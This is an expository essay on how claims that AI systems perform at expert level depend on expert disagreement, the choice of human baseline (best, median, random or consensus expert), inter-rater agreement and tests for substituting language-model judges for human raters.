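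The shared part of reviewers' scores, which Cortes and Lawrence call "objective quality", can also reflect a shared fashion or blind spot. They found that, seven years later, accepted papers' scores had almost no correlation with their citation counts (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05), though scores did correlate with citations among rejected papers. Citations are only a proxy for quality, and the narrow range of scores among accepted papers makes any correlation hard to see, but the pattern fits the committees' trouble in agreeing on the best work.

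### Predicting nine experts one at a time

If experts disagree because they hold different standards, a system should be able to learn each expert's standard separately, and it should do better when told what that standard is. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. Three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. They rated each proposal on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. A language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, then predicted each expert's scores, and only exact matches counted as correct.

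When the model had no information about the expert, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 to 33.8 per cent, depending on the expert. Lin and colleagues also tried giving it examples in the prompt, fine-tuning it on each expert's scores, and model editing, which makes small targeted changes to the model's weights. With the best method for each expert, accuracy still ranged from 22.8 to 45.9 per cent.

The low starting figures are weaker evidence about the experts than they seem. One expert's figure rose from 9.4 per cent to 45.9 per cent after fine-tuning, the highest final figure of all. That expert was evidently quite predictable, and the model had started with very different scoring habits, perhaps including a different idea of an average mark.

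When the model editing used only an expert's professional background, accuracy ranged from 20.3 to 38.6 per cent. More surprisingly, adding the criteria the experts said they used lowered accuracy for seven of the nine, by as much as 13.3 points. It made no difference for one expert and raised accuracy by two points for the other. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of expert judgement is tacit, so experts can't fully put it into words.

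That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out more mundane explanations. LLaMA-3.1-8B is a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same criteria. Lin and colleagues tested only one editing technique, and they collected the criteria after the experts had finished scoring, so some of the answers may be rationalisations. The finding is a good reason to doubt that a questionnaire captures an expert's standard, but it is weak evidence that no description could.

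Accuracy also varied by dimension, from 36.4 per cent for technical validity to 4.1 per cent for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute this to whether the proposal contains the information an expert needs to judge each dimension. Market size doesn't fit this explanation very well, because it was among the easier dimensions to predict, at 34.5 per cent, even though they list it among those that often call for outside knowledge.

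### How disagreement hides skill

Disagreement among experts, whatever its source, lowers the score that anyone can expect when the answer key is the experts' majority vote. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain this by comparing an expert's answer to the flip of a biased coin. They assume that if three out of five experts gave an item the majority label, another expert of the same kind has a 0.6 chance of giving it too. On a test of 100 such items, that expert's expected accuracy is 60 per cent, however skilled the experts are, and the chance of scoring at least 80 is about 1.6 in 100,000. When nine out of ten experts agree on each item, the chance of scoring at least 80 is 99 per cent.

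A test of the prediction used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for several kinds of finding. Three other radiologists, tested on these X-rays, had an average accuracy of 0.95 where the five had agreed and 0.63 where the five had split three to two, close to the coin model's prediction.

The gap between strong and weak performers shrinks at the same time. One of the labels was for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. On the 345 X-rays where all five radiologists agreed about these, the three human test-takers had an accuracy of 0.98, against 0.72 for both Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. On the 50 X-rays with a three-to-two split, the humans scored 0.67 and the models 0.62 and 0.60, so the humans' lead fell from 26 points to between five and seven. On the F1 score, which balances missed findings against false alarms, the two models were slightly ahead of the human test-takers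 on the split cases. Someone who tested only on those cases could have concluded that AI had reached expert level at identifying support devices, even though it was far behind when the correct label was clear.

Elangovan and colleagues found a similar reversal between models, with Gemini 2.5 appearing better than Gemini 3 on disputed items and worse on agreed ones. They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, but small samples can still make those results misleading. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists' F1 lead over Gemini 3 was two points overall but 35 points on the 162 X-rays where the panel was unanimous. Only about six of those X-rays showed the condition, so a few errors could change the score substantially.

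The advice to rely on cases where experts agree works for radiology because unanimous radiologists are usually right about whether a pacemaker is present. It is harder to apply in criticism, where the agreed cases are often the least interesting. Nearly any critic can tell a competent sonnet from greeting-card verse, so a system that can do the same has shown little expertise. A system with better judgement than critics would differ from them on the cases they dispute, where scoring by majority vote would mark many of its best answers wrong. Other scoring rules use more of the information in a split vote, but they are still based on the experts' answers.

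### Telling the sources apart

An evaluator can partly find out why experts disagree. The simplest test is to have the same people score the same items again. In the example, Dunn's and Ellis's average marks for the plain essay differ by two, which is no more than each person's own marks changed from one marking to the next. Their averages for the ornate essay differ by six, so there is a lasting difference to explain. Rescoring can't show whether that difference comes from a mistake or a preference, because a person may repeat either one consistently.

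A changed score is ambiguous too, because the expert may have been careless the first time or the second, or may have learned something in between. Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals after about three months. Only 37.5 per cent of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't state how many scores they compared, and these percentages are possible with as few as eight.

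The evaluator can check whether the question was ambiguous by asking a narrower one. On the 2021 NeurIPS form, reviewers gave one overall score and had to decide for themselves how to weigh originality against clarity. Separate scores would show whether two reviewers disagreed about a paper's clarity or only about how much clarity matters. Asking experts to compare cases can also help. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that people tend to agree more about which of two colleagues has better relationship skills than about whether one of them deserves a "two" or a "four".

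A clearer question may impose a standard on experts instead of revealing one they share. Federal sentencing guidelines in the United States narrowed the differences between judges for a time. According to Kahneman's interview with Nesterak, the differences returned to roughly their earlier level once the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 2005, and the judges were happier. The judges had evidently understood the rules but had not come to share the idea of justice behind them, so their agreement under the guidelines was not evidence of a shared standard.

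Discussion is the best way to expose errors of fact, since a reviewer who has overlooked a faulty proof will normally give way when a colleague points it out. But if people give way without learning anything new, they may be agreeing only out of politeness or deference. Sibony describes how a group's estimates of inflation drift towards the boss's once the boss has spoken. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) cites measurements from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, where disagreement among a paper's reviewers fell by 9 to 10 per cent after the authors replied.

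If reviewers converge because they have found the truth about a paper, separate committees should converge too. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before the replies and discussion to 0.586 afterwards. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so an evaluator who had seen only one committee would have recorded complete expert agreement.

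If experts record their judgements before a discussion and their reasons for any later change, it is easier to tell whether they were persuaded or just conformed. These records don't settle the disagreements that remain. When the NeurIPS chairs showed senior reviewers the other committee's reasons, reviewers stood by the original decision in 45 per cent of responses and accepted that the other committee had been right in only 7 per cent. Those who stood by the original decision may have had a different standard, or they may have been wrong and unwilling to say so.

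## Best-expert, median-expert and consensus baselines

Even after an evaluator has chosen a panel, a claim that a system performs at expert level may mean that it matches the panel's strongest member, a typical member, the members' combined judgement, or whichever member happened to do the task. The same system can match one of these and fall well short of another.

### Four baselines

| Baseline | What the system has to match | What the name leaves open |
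|---|---|---|
| Best expert | The strongest expert in a stated group | Whether the evaluator picks that person before or after seeing the results, and whether one person has to be best overall or a different person can be best on each task |
| Median expert | The level that half of a stated group reach or exceed | How many people the evaluator tested to find the middle |
| Randomly drawn expert | One member of the group, picked without regard to skill | How many draws the result rests on |
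| Consensus | The combined judgement of several experts, treated as one performer | How many experts take part, and whether they vote, average their scores or discuss |

The choice of group affects all three baselines. A study of book reviewing could recruit from everyone who posts reviews online, staff critics at national newspapers or scholars of the modern novel, and the median member of one group might rank near the bottom of another.

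Definitions of expert level rarely refer to a randomly drawn expert, but evaluators often end up using one as the baseline because it is cheap. If a company pays one lawyer to draft each contract and compares the drafts with a system's, each human draft comes from a random member of the group of lawyers who took the job. Over many contracts, the baseline becomes the mean expert, who can differ from the median expert if skill is skewed.

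### How group size changes the best expert

If experts' skill at a task is normally distributed, the median expert is at the mean, and a system one standard deviation above the mean is better than 84 per cent of experts. Whether the system is better than the best expert recruited for an evaluation depends on how many experts the evaluator recruits.

| Experts recruited | Average level of the best one | Chance that the system beats them all |
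|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 42% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 18% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3% |

The first row is the randomly drawn expert. The last column is 0.84 multiplied by itself once for each additional expert, since the system has to beat every one of them. The system is ahead of the average best of two experts but behind the average best of five, although neither the system nor the profession has changed. The median doesn't rise with group size. Some groups of five will be stronger than others, but their medians average 0, and the system beats a group's median about 97 times in 100.

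This example assumes that everyone's work can be placed on one scale of quality. Chess ratings come close to such a scale. If two examiners rank the same ten writers in different orders, there may be two candidates for "best writer", and there is no single distribution from which to calculate a baseline.

### Luck in the top score

The example also assumes that the evaluator knows each expert's exact skill. In practice the evaluator sees only scores, which are partly luck. Suppose the scores have a reliability of 0.5, so that half of their variance comes from lasting differences in skill. That isn't unusually low for expert judgement, given that the average scores from the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 correlated at less than 0.6.

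When luck adds as much variance as skill, scores spread √2 times as widely as skill does. The highest of five scores therefore averages 1.16 × 1.41, or 1.64, standard deviations of skill above the mean. The expert who got it was probably both skilled and lucky, and their expected skill is only half as far above the mean, at 0.82. If the evaluator knows the system's level precisely, perhaps from running it many times, the system at 1 scores below this expert but should be expected to beat the same expert on the next set of tasks.

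Scoring each expert several times and averaging the results reduces the problem.

| Scores per expert | Reliability of the average | Top average among five experts | Expected true skill of that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

If an evaluator picks the best expert after seeing the scores and then uses those same scores as the baseline, the baseline will be higher than that expert could reliably reach. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the expert on one set of tasks and running the comparison on another. In criticism, though, both sets of scores have to come from other people's judgements, and judges may agree least about the best work, as the NeurIPS committees did.

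Taking the best result on each task raises the baseline further. If the same five experts do eight tasks each, at a reliability of 0.5 per task, the strongest one averages about 1.23 over all eight. A composite of the top score on each task averages 1.64, and adding tasks doesn't lower it. Nobody on the panel performs at that level. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a composite of this kind, taking the best human attempt on each of eight AI research tasks. The composite makes more sense when experts have real specialities, because a client could then hire a different person for each task.

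Whether a model outperforms human experts can depend on which expert it is compared with. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated the correctness, significance and supporting evidence of 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On a composite of the three criteria, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent, against 48.2 per cent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the top-rated reviewer, but they beat the lowest-rated one on every criterion.

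"Top-rated" here means the best of about three reviewers, because a typical paper had about three reviews. Picking the top reviewer from the ratings also favors the humans, since a high rating can be partly luck, and this makes GPT-5.2's lead more impressive. However, the AI reviewers were told to make at most five criticisms per paper and averaged about four, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. A reviewer who lists only a few strong criticisms may get a better average rating than one who also lists minor ones, and the human reviewers had no reason to leave the minor ones out.

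### Combining several experts

A group of experts can be more accurate than any of its members. If five experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time is more accurate than each expert but less accurate than the majority. If all five experts made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70 per cent of the time, and the system would be more accurate than the group as well.

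Forecasting has outcomes, so researchers can measure how much combining judgements helps. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, explain that "superforecaster-level" can refer to either the top individual forecasters or the pooled forecast of several experts. They cite a comparison from summer 2024 that used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.096, the median forecast of the general public 0.121 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.122. The model, long since superseded, only roughly matched the public's median forecast, but Lee and colleagues think it likely that AI had already passed the average individual in that group, because taking the median cancels out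 much of the individuals' error.

Voting suits labels, averaging suits scores, and discussion can work for either. These methods can produce different results, so an evaluator who reports a consensus should say how the group reached it.

In a field without outcome measures, a consensus often also serves as the answer key. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of labelling brief awakenings in sleep recordings, scores an AI model and individual human annotators against the annotators' consensus and finds no significant difference between the model and the average annotator. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) similarly compares AI ratings with the mean of fifteen reviewers. These designs can show that a system is closer to the consensus than a typical expert is, but not that it is better than the consensus,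 because the consensus always gets a perfect score against itself. To test whether a system outperforms the panel, an evaluator needs some other standard to score both against.

A consensus is much harder to define for an essay or a design. If five critics each write an essay on *King Lear*, nobody can average the results. The critics could write one essay together, but its quality would depend on how well they collaborated and who did the final edit. They could also vote for the best of the five, but the winner would be one critic's work, so this would be a best-expert baseline with the panel as judges.

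Another option is to keep only the points the experts share. Kim and colleagues found that a second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the points in a given human review. A review limited to shared points would therefore drop most of what each reviewer noticed, including observations that only one of them knew enough to make. Merging all the points would keep those observations, but it would also keep everyone's mistakes and produce a longer review than any reviewer chose to write.

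### The human scores behind early "superhuman" claims

Around 2020, language models began to beat the human scores on popular tests of language understanding, and some people concluded that the models had superhuman abilities. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from, mainly for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, and two versions of SQuAD, a test of answering questions about Wikipedia passages. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD.

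The word "human" referred to several of the baselines in the table above. On most SuperGLUE tasks it meant a majority vote, usually of five people. On the Word in Context task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it meant the average of individual people's scores. The original SQuAD collected at least three answers to each question, treated one as the human answer and scored it against the others, which amounts to using a randomly drawn rater. SQuAD 2.0 used a majority vote. The best systems beat the human baseline by 8.3 points on the original and 4.1 on the later version, but the versions also differ in other ways, so the smaller gap can't be attributed entirely to the voting rule.

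People also answered only samples of the test questions, while the systems answered all of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human score of 89.0 per cent came from 100 questions, or 3 per cent of the test. That sample size gives a standard error of about three points, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points could easily be chance.

Participants' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and the researchers had not disclosed it for one task. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some of the human scores. They also found errors in the answer keys that a system can learn to reproduce from the training data but a careful person cannot. Most of the participants were crowdworkers, so even if a system had beaten them fairly, that would not have shown it was better than experts. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't support claims of superhuman performance,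 but didn't show that people were still ahead either.

Those tests are in the past, but different human baselines still appear under one label. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets AI scores beside human ones on several benchmarks. It lists the diagnosis of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* among those where AI has "crossed the expert baseline", but the humans were generalist physicians who could not search for information. On two other benchmarks, the human score is assumed to be 100 per cent because people routinely do such tasks. The chart discloses all of this only in the note beneath it.

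### Definitions by percentile

Expert level can also mean a position in the distribution of human performance. In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scale of progress towards artificial general intelligence. A system is "Competent" at a task if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. On the normal scale used earlier, the 90th percentile is at 1.28 and the 99th at 2.33, so the system at 1 would be Competent.

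"Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill at any level. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing with that of everyone who is literate and fluent in English. Professional writers are a small and presumably strong part of that group, so a system could qualify as Expert while writing worse than the median professional.

An example in "Levels of AGI" shows how easily the reference group can shift. The paper defines Expert as at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but it rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are of higher quality than most people could draw. "Most people" includes those who can't draw, and being better than most is a lower standard than the 90th percentile. A comparison with working illustrators might have given a very different rating.

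*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind proposal, avoids the word "expert". It recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education, then reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms on each of ten cognitive faculties. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. High percentiles have a similar problem in small studies. With twenty participants, an evaluator can't tell the 96th percentile from the 99th, because either way the system has beaten all twenty.

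A percentile also requires someone to rank everybody's work. Burnell and colleagues call the quality of creative work "highly subjective and domain specific", and they propose testing mental processes that contribute to creativity instead of creativity itself. That is a reasonable way to study cognition, but it doesn't give a percentile for the quality of a poem.

Percentile definitions rank a system against individuals, while some other definitions compare it with groups. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) reserves "superintelligence" for a system that, among other conditions, surpasses "expert ensembles" by a statistically significant margin on every family of tasks tested. The system in the voting example beats every individual expert but loses to five of them together. It would fail the ensemble standard, but it would meet Morris and colleagues' standard for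 Superhuman on that task if those experts were the best people alive.

### Reporting what the baseline was

Reporting standards can make these choices visible. *BetterBench* (2024) gives a benchmark full marks for reporting human performance only if its developers state the result and explain how they measured it, including whether the people were an average or an expert group. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for much more. Their standard applies to reports on whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, though they say extending it to other fields would be relatively straightforward.

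McCaslin and colleagues point out that the term "expert" can be interpreted in many ways. A developer who uses a human baseline should therefore report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. The report should also include summary statistics with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the human and model versions of the test. It should describe the time and resources people had and what motivated them to do well, since tired or badly paid experts make a model look stronger than it is.

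The standard lets developers choose which summary statistic to report, provided they justify it, so a report can comply fully while giving only a mean. In the standard's invented example, 15 experts average 62 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 51.7 to 72.3. This interval implies a standard deviation of nearly 19 points between experts. If their scores were roughly normally distributed, the best of the 15 would probably have scored above 90. A reader would have to do this calculation to find out that a model scoring 75 was clearly above the average expert but far below the best. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing each person's answers, which would let readers work out the best, median or majority score.

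When a human baseline isn't feasible, McCaslin and colleagues accept other reference points, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts. They suggest the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. This produces a consensus about what score would be worrying, but it doesn't measure how well the experts would do.

### Matching the baseline to the question

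For a publisher that wants to know whether a system could replace the freelancers who report on manuscripts, the right baseline is an expert drawn at random from those available at a freelancer's price, because the publisher would otherwise hire one of them. The median is a useful summary, but a publisher worried about terrible reports also needs to know how bad the worst reports are from both the system and the freelancers. The freelancers should have whatever tools they normally use. Morris and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which they would compare with drivers who have modern safety aids.

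A system meant to replace a panel has to be compared with a consensus baseline. A system that beats each member of a prize jury may still choose worse than the jury does, if the jurors' mistakes tend to cancel out. The comparison also has to reproduce the jury's real procedure, since jurors who vote without meeting may choose differently from jurors who discuss the entries first.

The imitation ceiling depends on the people whose work the system learned from, and an evaluator may not be able to recruit them. A system trained on the work of thousands of critics that outperforms the median critic has passed the ceiling if "expert level" means a typical expert, but not if it means the best critic in the training data.

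Claims that a system extends what people can do need the most demanding baseline, which is the best work anyone could produce with enough time, good tools and colleagues. Beating the best expert in a small study is weak evidence for such a claim. In the normal example, a system two standard deviations above the mean would beat the average top score among twenty recruits, but about 230 people in a profession of 10,000 would still be better.

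## How a system can agree with experts more than they agree with each other

A system can agree with experts more closely than the experts agree with one another, though many machine-learning researchers believe it cannot. They reason that if two critics give the same verdict on 68 per cent of novels, no system could agree with either of them on more than 68 per cent. This argument restates the imitation ceiling in terms of inter-rater agreement.

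Suppose that 80 per cent of critics would call a certain novel good and the other 20 per cent would call it bad. Two critics picked at random both say "good" 64 per cent of the time and both say "bad" 4 per cent of the time, so they agree 68 per cent of the time. A system that says "good" agrees with a randomly picked critic 80 per cent of the time. The system can exceed the critics' 68 per cent without having read the novel well, because it only has to give the majority's answer every time, whereas a randomly picked critic gives the minority's answer one time in five.

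### The square root of the agreement

Something similar happens with scores. Suppose each rater's score for an item is the sum of a component that all raters share and some noise that is particular to that rater:

rater's score = S + noise

Scale the scores so that each rater's have a variance of 1. If the noise is independent between raters, S is the only thing that two raters have in common, so the correlation between them, r, equals the variance of S. Now take a system that outputs S exactly. Its covariance with each rater is also r. But its own scores have a standard deviation of √r instead of 1, because they contain no noise, and dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

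correlation between the system and each rater = r / √r = √r

If raters correlate with one another at 0.37, the system correlates with each of them at 0.61, which is the square root of 0.37. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is always larger than the number, so the system can always agree with the raters more than they agree with each other. The gap is larger when the raters disagree a lot. If they correlated at 0.81, the system would reach only 0.90.

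If we use the correlation between two experts' scores, r, as the measure of their reliability, a system's scores can correlate with one expert's scores at up to √r, which is higher than r when r is between 0 and 1. People commonly mistake r for the limit. Even the √r limit applies only to a system that gives the same answer whichever expert it is compared with. The "noise" in an expert's scores may include lasting personal tastes, and a system that learned those tastes could agree with that expert even more closely.

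The derivation holds even if S is a blind spot that the raters share and not the quality of the work.

### A belief that outlived its counterexamples

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) describes a 2017 search by Boguslav and Cohen for evidence that agreement between raters limits machine performance. Neither they nor a professional literature search service could find any. They did find 20 systems, described in six papers, that had already passed the supposed limit, on tasks that included detecting deception. Five years later, other researchers had cited Boguslav and Cohen's paper only seven times, and the claim that rater agreement limits machine performance was still appearing in university lectures and well-known journals.

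The mistake can lead researchers to spend money on data they don't need. Richie and colleagues give the example of researchers who collected new word-similarity ratings partly because systems had reached the agreement ceiling on the older sets. If that ceiling was not real, the researchers could still have used the older ratings to distinguish better systems from worse ones.

To isolate the effect, researchers simulated two annotators who sort items into two classes. Each item has a number, and the higher the number, the more likely an annotator is to put the item in the positive class. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels. The annotators and the model then labelled the same 100 test items. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.16 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement,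 while the model's agreement with them averaged about 0.35. The model had learned which class was more probable for each item and always chose that one, while the annotators sometimes chose the other.

The two simulated annotators follow the same rule, so they could also be one person labelling the items twice. A system can therefore agree with someone more closely than that person agrees with their own earlier judgements.

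In further simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds and made them less erratic, and the model still outperformed them across a broad range of settings. It could do worse than the annotators when they relied on a variable missing from its input. This may be why agreement between annotators seemed for so long to be a ceiling on model performance. Older systems didn't capture much of what people were responding to, so they usually did worse than the people.

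### Eighty raters and a stopwatch

A recent study of spoken English has enough raters to show the effect clearly. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) tested an automatic scorer on 130 short speeches by English learners from ten Asian language backgrounds. About 80 trained raters had scored each speech from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, including fluency.

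The scorer combines five measures taken from the recording, such as the share of time the learner was silent and the number of words between pauses, with a fluency score from a language model. The model, DeepSeek-chat, based its score on a transcript that included information about the pauses. Uehara used earlier research to decide in advance whether a higher value on each measure meant more or less fluency, and used the human ratings only to check the results.

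| Fluency scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater with another, on average | 0.39 |
| One rater with the consensus, mean | 0.62 |
| One rater with the consensus, median | 0.73 |
| One rater with the consensus, 75th percentile | 0.80 |
| The system with the consensus | 0.82 |
| The best rater with the consensus | 0.88 |

The mean of 0.62 is close to the formula's prediction, since the square root of 0.39 is also 0.62 and the average of 80 raters contains very little individual noise. The system's figure, 0.818 before rounding, is higher than those of 81 per cent of the raters.

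An average of 80 people is much easier to agree with than one person, so comparing the system's 0.82 directly with the 0.39 between raters would be misleading. The study makes a fairer comparison, on the same speeches, between the system's agreement with the consensus and each rater's agreement with the consensus of the others. A rough calculation also gives the system's agreement with individuals. Allowing for the small amount of noise left in the consensus, the system correlates with the shared component of the ratings at about 0.83, and an average rater does so at about 0.61. If the system's errors are unrelated to individual raters' quirks, it should correlate with an individual at about 0.50, which is still above 0.39.

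Uehara is the sole author and works for Aflo Technologies, the company whose website hosts the system. The scoring code is not public, and the archive's licence forbids redistributing the ratings, although other researchers can apply for a copy. The result also depends somewhat on how the learner's voice is separated from the interviewer's. With a second method, which worked on 125 speeches, the system's correlation was about 0.78. That would still put it above the median rater, but below the 75th percentile instead of just above it.

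The study's main "human ceiling" is the raters' mean agreement, 0.62. This is well below the median of 0.73, so a minority of raters with very low agreement must be pulling it down. Uehara reports that the system also beats the median, which is better evidence than beating the mean.

### Which human labels to score against

Uehara scored the system against an average of the raters. For yes-or-no labels, the usual equivalent is a majority vote. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that scoring against a majority vote is often a mistake. They recommend scoring the system against one rater at a time and averaging the results.

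Three short stories show how the two methods can give different results. Nine out of ten critics think the first story is good, and four out of ten think each of the others is good. One system approves all three stories and another rejects all three.

| | Agreement with individual critics | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Approves all three | 17 of 30 verdicts | 1 of 3 stories |
| Rejects all three | 13 of 30 verdicts | 2 of 3 stories |

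A majority vote gives a narrow split and near-unanimity the same label, so a system can score higher than another even when nearly everyone disagrees with its verdict on one of the stories. Adding critics to the panel does not solve this. If 60 per cent of people would approve a story, a system that approves it agrees with 60 per cent of them, but it matches the majority of a three-person panel 65 per cent of the time and the majority of a very large panel almost always.

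Whether this distortion matters depends on two properties of the task, which Resnick and colleagues call objectivity and equanimity. A task has objectivity if its items have a ground truth, as in radiology. It has equanimity if a mistake does the same harm whether or not the answer was obvious. A missed tumour is equally bad for the patient either way, but the hospital may face more legal trouble if nine in ten radiologists would have caught it, so the task lacks equanimity for the hospital.

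If either property is missing, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against individual raters. If a task has both, they recommend obtaining the correct answers for at least a sample of items. They prove that when nobody can obtain those answers, no fixed panel size guarantees that a system will get the score it would get against them. A panel of three can even rank two systems in the wrong order when a single rater would have ranked them correctly.

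They consider this last situation uncommon, because a truth that nobody can observe is usually a matter of opinion. It seems fairly common in strategy, where there is often a correct answer that nobody will ever observe, and a wrong choice does the same damage whether or not most strategists would have foreseen it. Ethics is harder to classify. Someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers might put them in the same category as strategy, while someone who thinks moral verdicts express attitudes would score the system against individuals. The evaluator can't choose a scoring method without taking some position on what kind of judgement is being scored.

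### How many raters a system is worth

Resnick and colleagues also propose a more informative way to report a result than "better than the average rater". Their measure, rater equivalence, is the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgement scores as well as the system does. To find it, an evaluator sets aside one rater's labels as the standard, forms panels of one, two, three and so on from the other raters, and scores each panel's combined answer against that standard. The evaluator repeats this with different raters set aside, then plots the average score against panel size to get a "power curve". The system's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the system's score.

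The speaking study supplies enough numbers for a rough power curve, although Uehara doesn't calculate one. If all the raters were equally reliable, with the single-rater reliability of 0.371 that the study reports, averaging their scores would give these correlations:

| Scores from | With the shared component | With one further rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2 raters | 0.74 | 0.45 |
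| 3 raters | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| The system | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 4 raters | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 80 raters | 0.99 | 0.60 |

So a system that beats four out of five raters individually is only as good as the combined judgment of fewer than four raters. The raters in the study are not equally reliable, so the true number could be somewhat different.

Published rater equivalences vary widely. Resnick and colleagues calculated an equivalence of 7.63 raters for a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, after adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies, and 4.24 without the adjustment. A system that judged the credibility of news events from tweets scored 0.48, so it was about as informative as asking one person about every second event. Reddit votes, used to predict which of two images people would prefer, were equivalent to 2.39 raters, even though most of the images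 had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

These figures depend on how the evaluator combines the panel's answers. The Reddit figure comes from a method that uses the pattern of labels on other items to estimate how likely the next rater is to give each answer. When the panel's answer was instead the share of its members who had chosen each image, the same votes appeared to be worth 11.41 people. Small panels did badly under that rule because it treated one vote for an image as near-certainty that everyone would prefer it. An evaluator can therefore make a system look better by combining the human answers badly.

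A system that predicted exactly what proportion of raters would give each label would have an infinite rater equivalence, the highest possible score, because no finite panel could do better. Since the score measures how well a system predicts the group's opinion, it can't show that a system's judgement is better than the group's.

### Tests for replacing a rater

Researchers who want to use a language model in place of a human rater usually need a decision, and two statistical procedures offer one.

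Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether a model can replace human raters by leaving out one rater at a time. For each item, they compare how well the model's answer and that rater's answer match those of the remaining raters. They then count how often each does at least as well as the other. They consider the model a justified replacement if it passes this comparison with at least half of the raters. The procedure needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items. On nine of the ten datasets they tried, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompting method.

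A model can pass without being as good as the person, because the test subtracts an allowance from the person's score to reflect the higher cost of human labels. The suggested allowance is largest for experts, at 0.2. Suppose the model does at least as well as an expert on 75 per cent of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 85 per cent. With enough items, the model passes. Using it may be sensible for someone with a budget, but it would be wrong to report that the model has reached expert level.

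Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that an unscrupulous evaluator could recruit weak raters to make a model look good. They also warn that a model is unlikely to pass their test when the raters disagree a lot, and they recommend other methods for inherently subjective tasks. They prove that the best possible judge under the test gives the majority's label on every item or, for numerical scores, the raters' average.

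The test also requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *ALTRA-TEST*. They repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and check whether agreement among the three falls. The model passes if they can be confident that disagreement has grown by less than 10 per cent. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

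The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With one standard prompting method, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, and 95 passed when each model used the method that suited it best. In 49 of the 71, adding the model raised agreement within the panel. On Scruples, a collection of real-life anecdotes on which people had given moral verdicts, human agreement was 0.38, and it rose to 0.45 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person.

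For one dataset, Omar and colleagues could check whether passing meant being accurate, because the images had established labels. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as the average human, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging for tasks like naming the object in a photograph, where people are right 94 per cent of the time and the answers they share are mostly correct. Scruples has no established answers to check against. The rise in agreement there shows that the model gives more typical verdicts than a typical person does, which could mean that it judges moral questions better or that it is more conventional.

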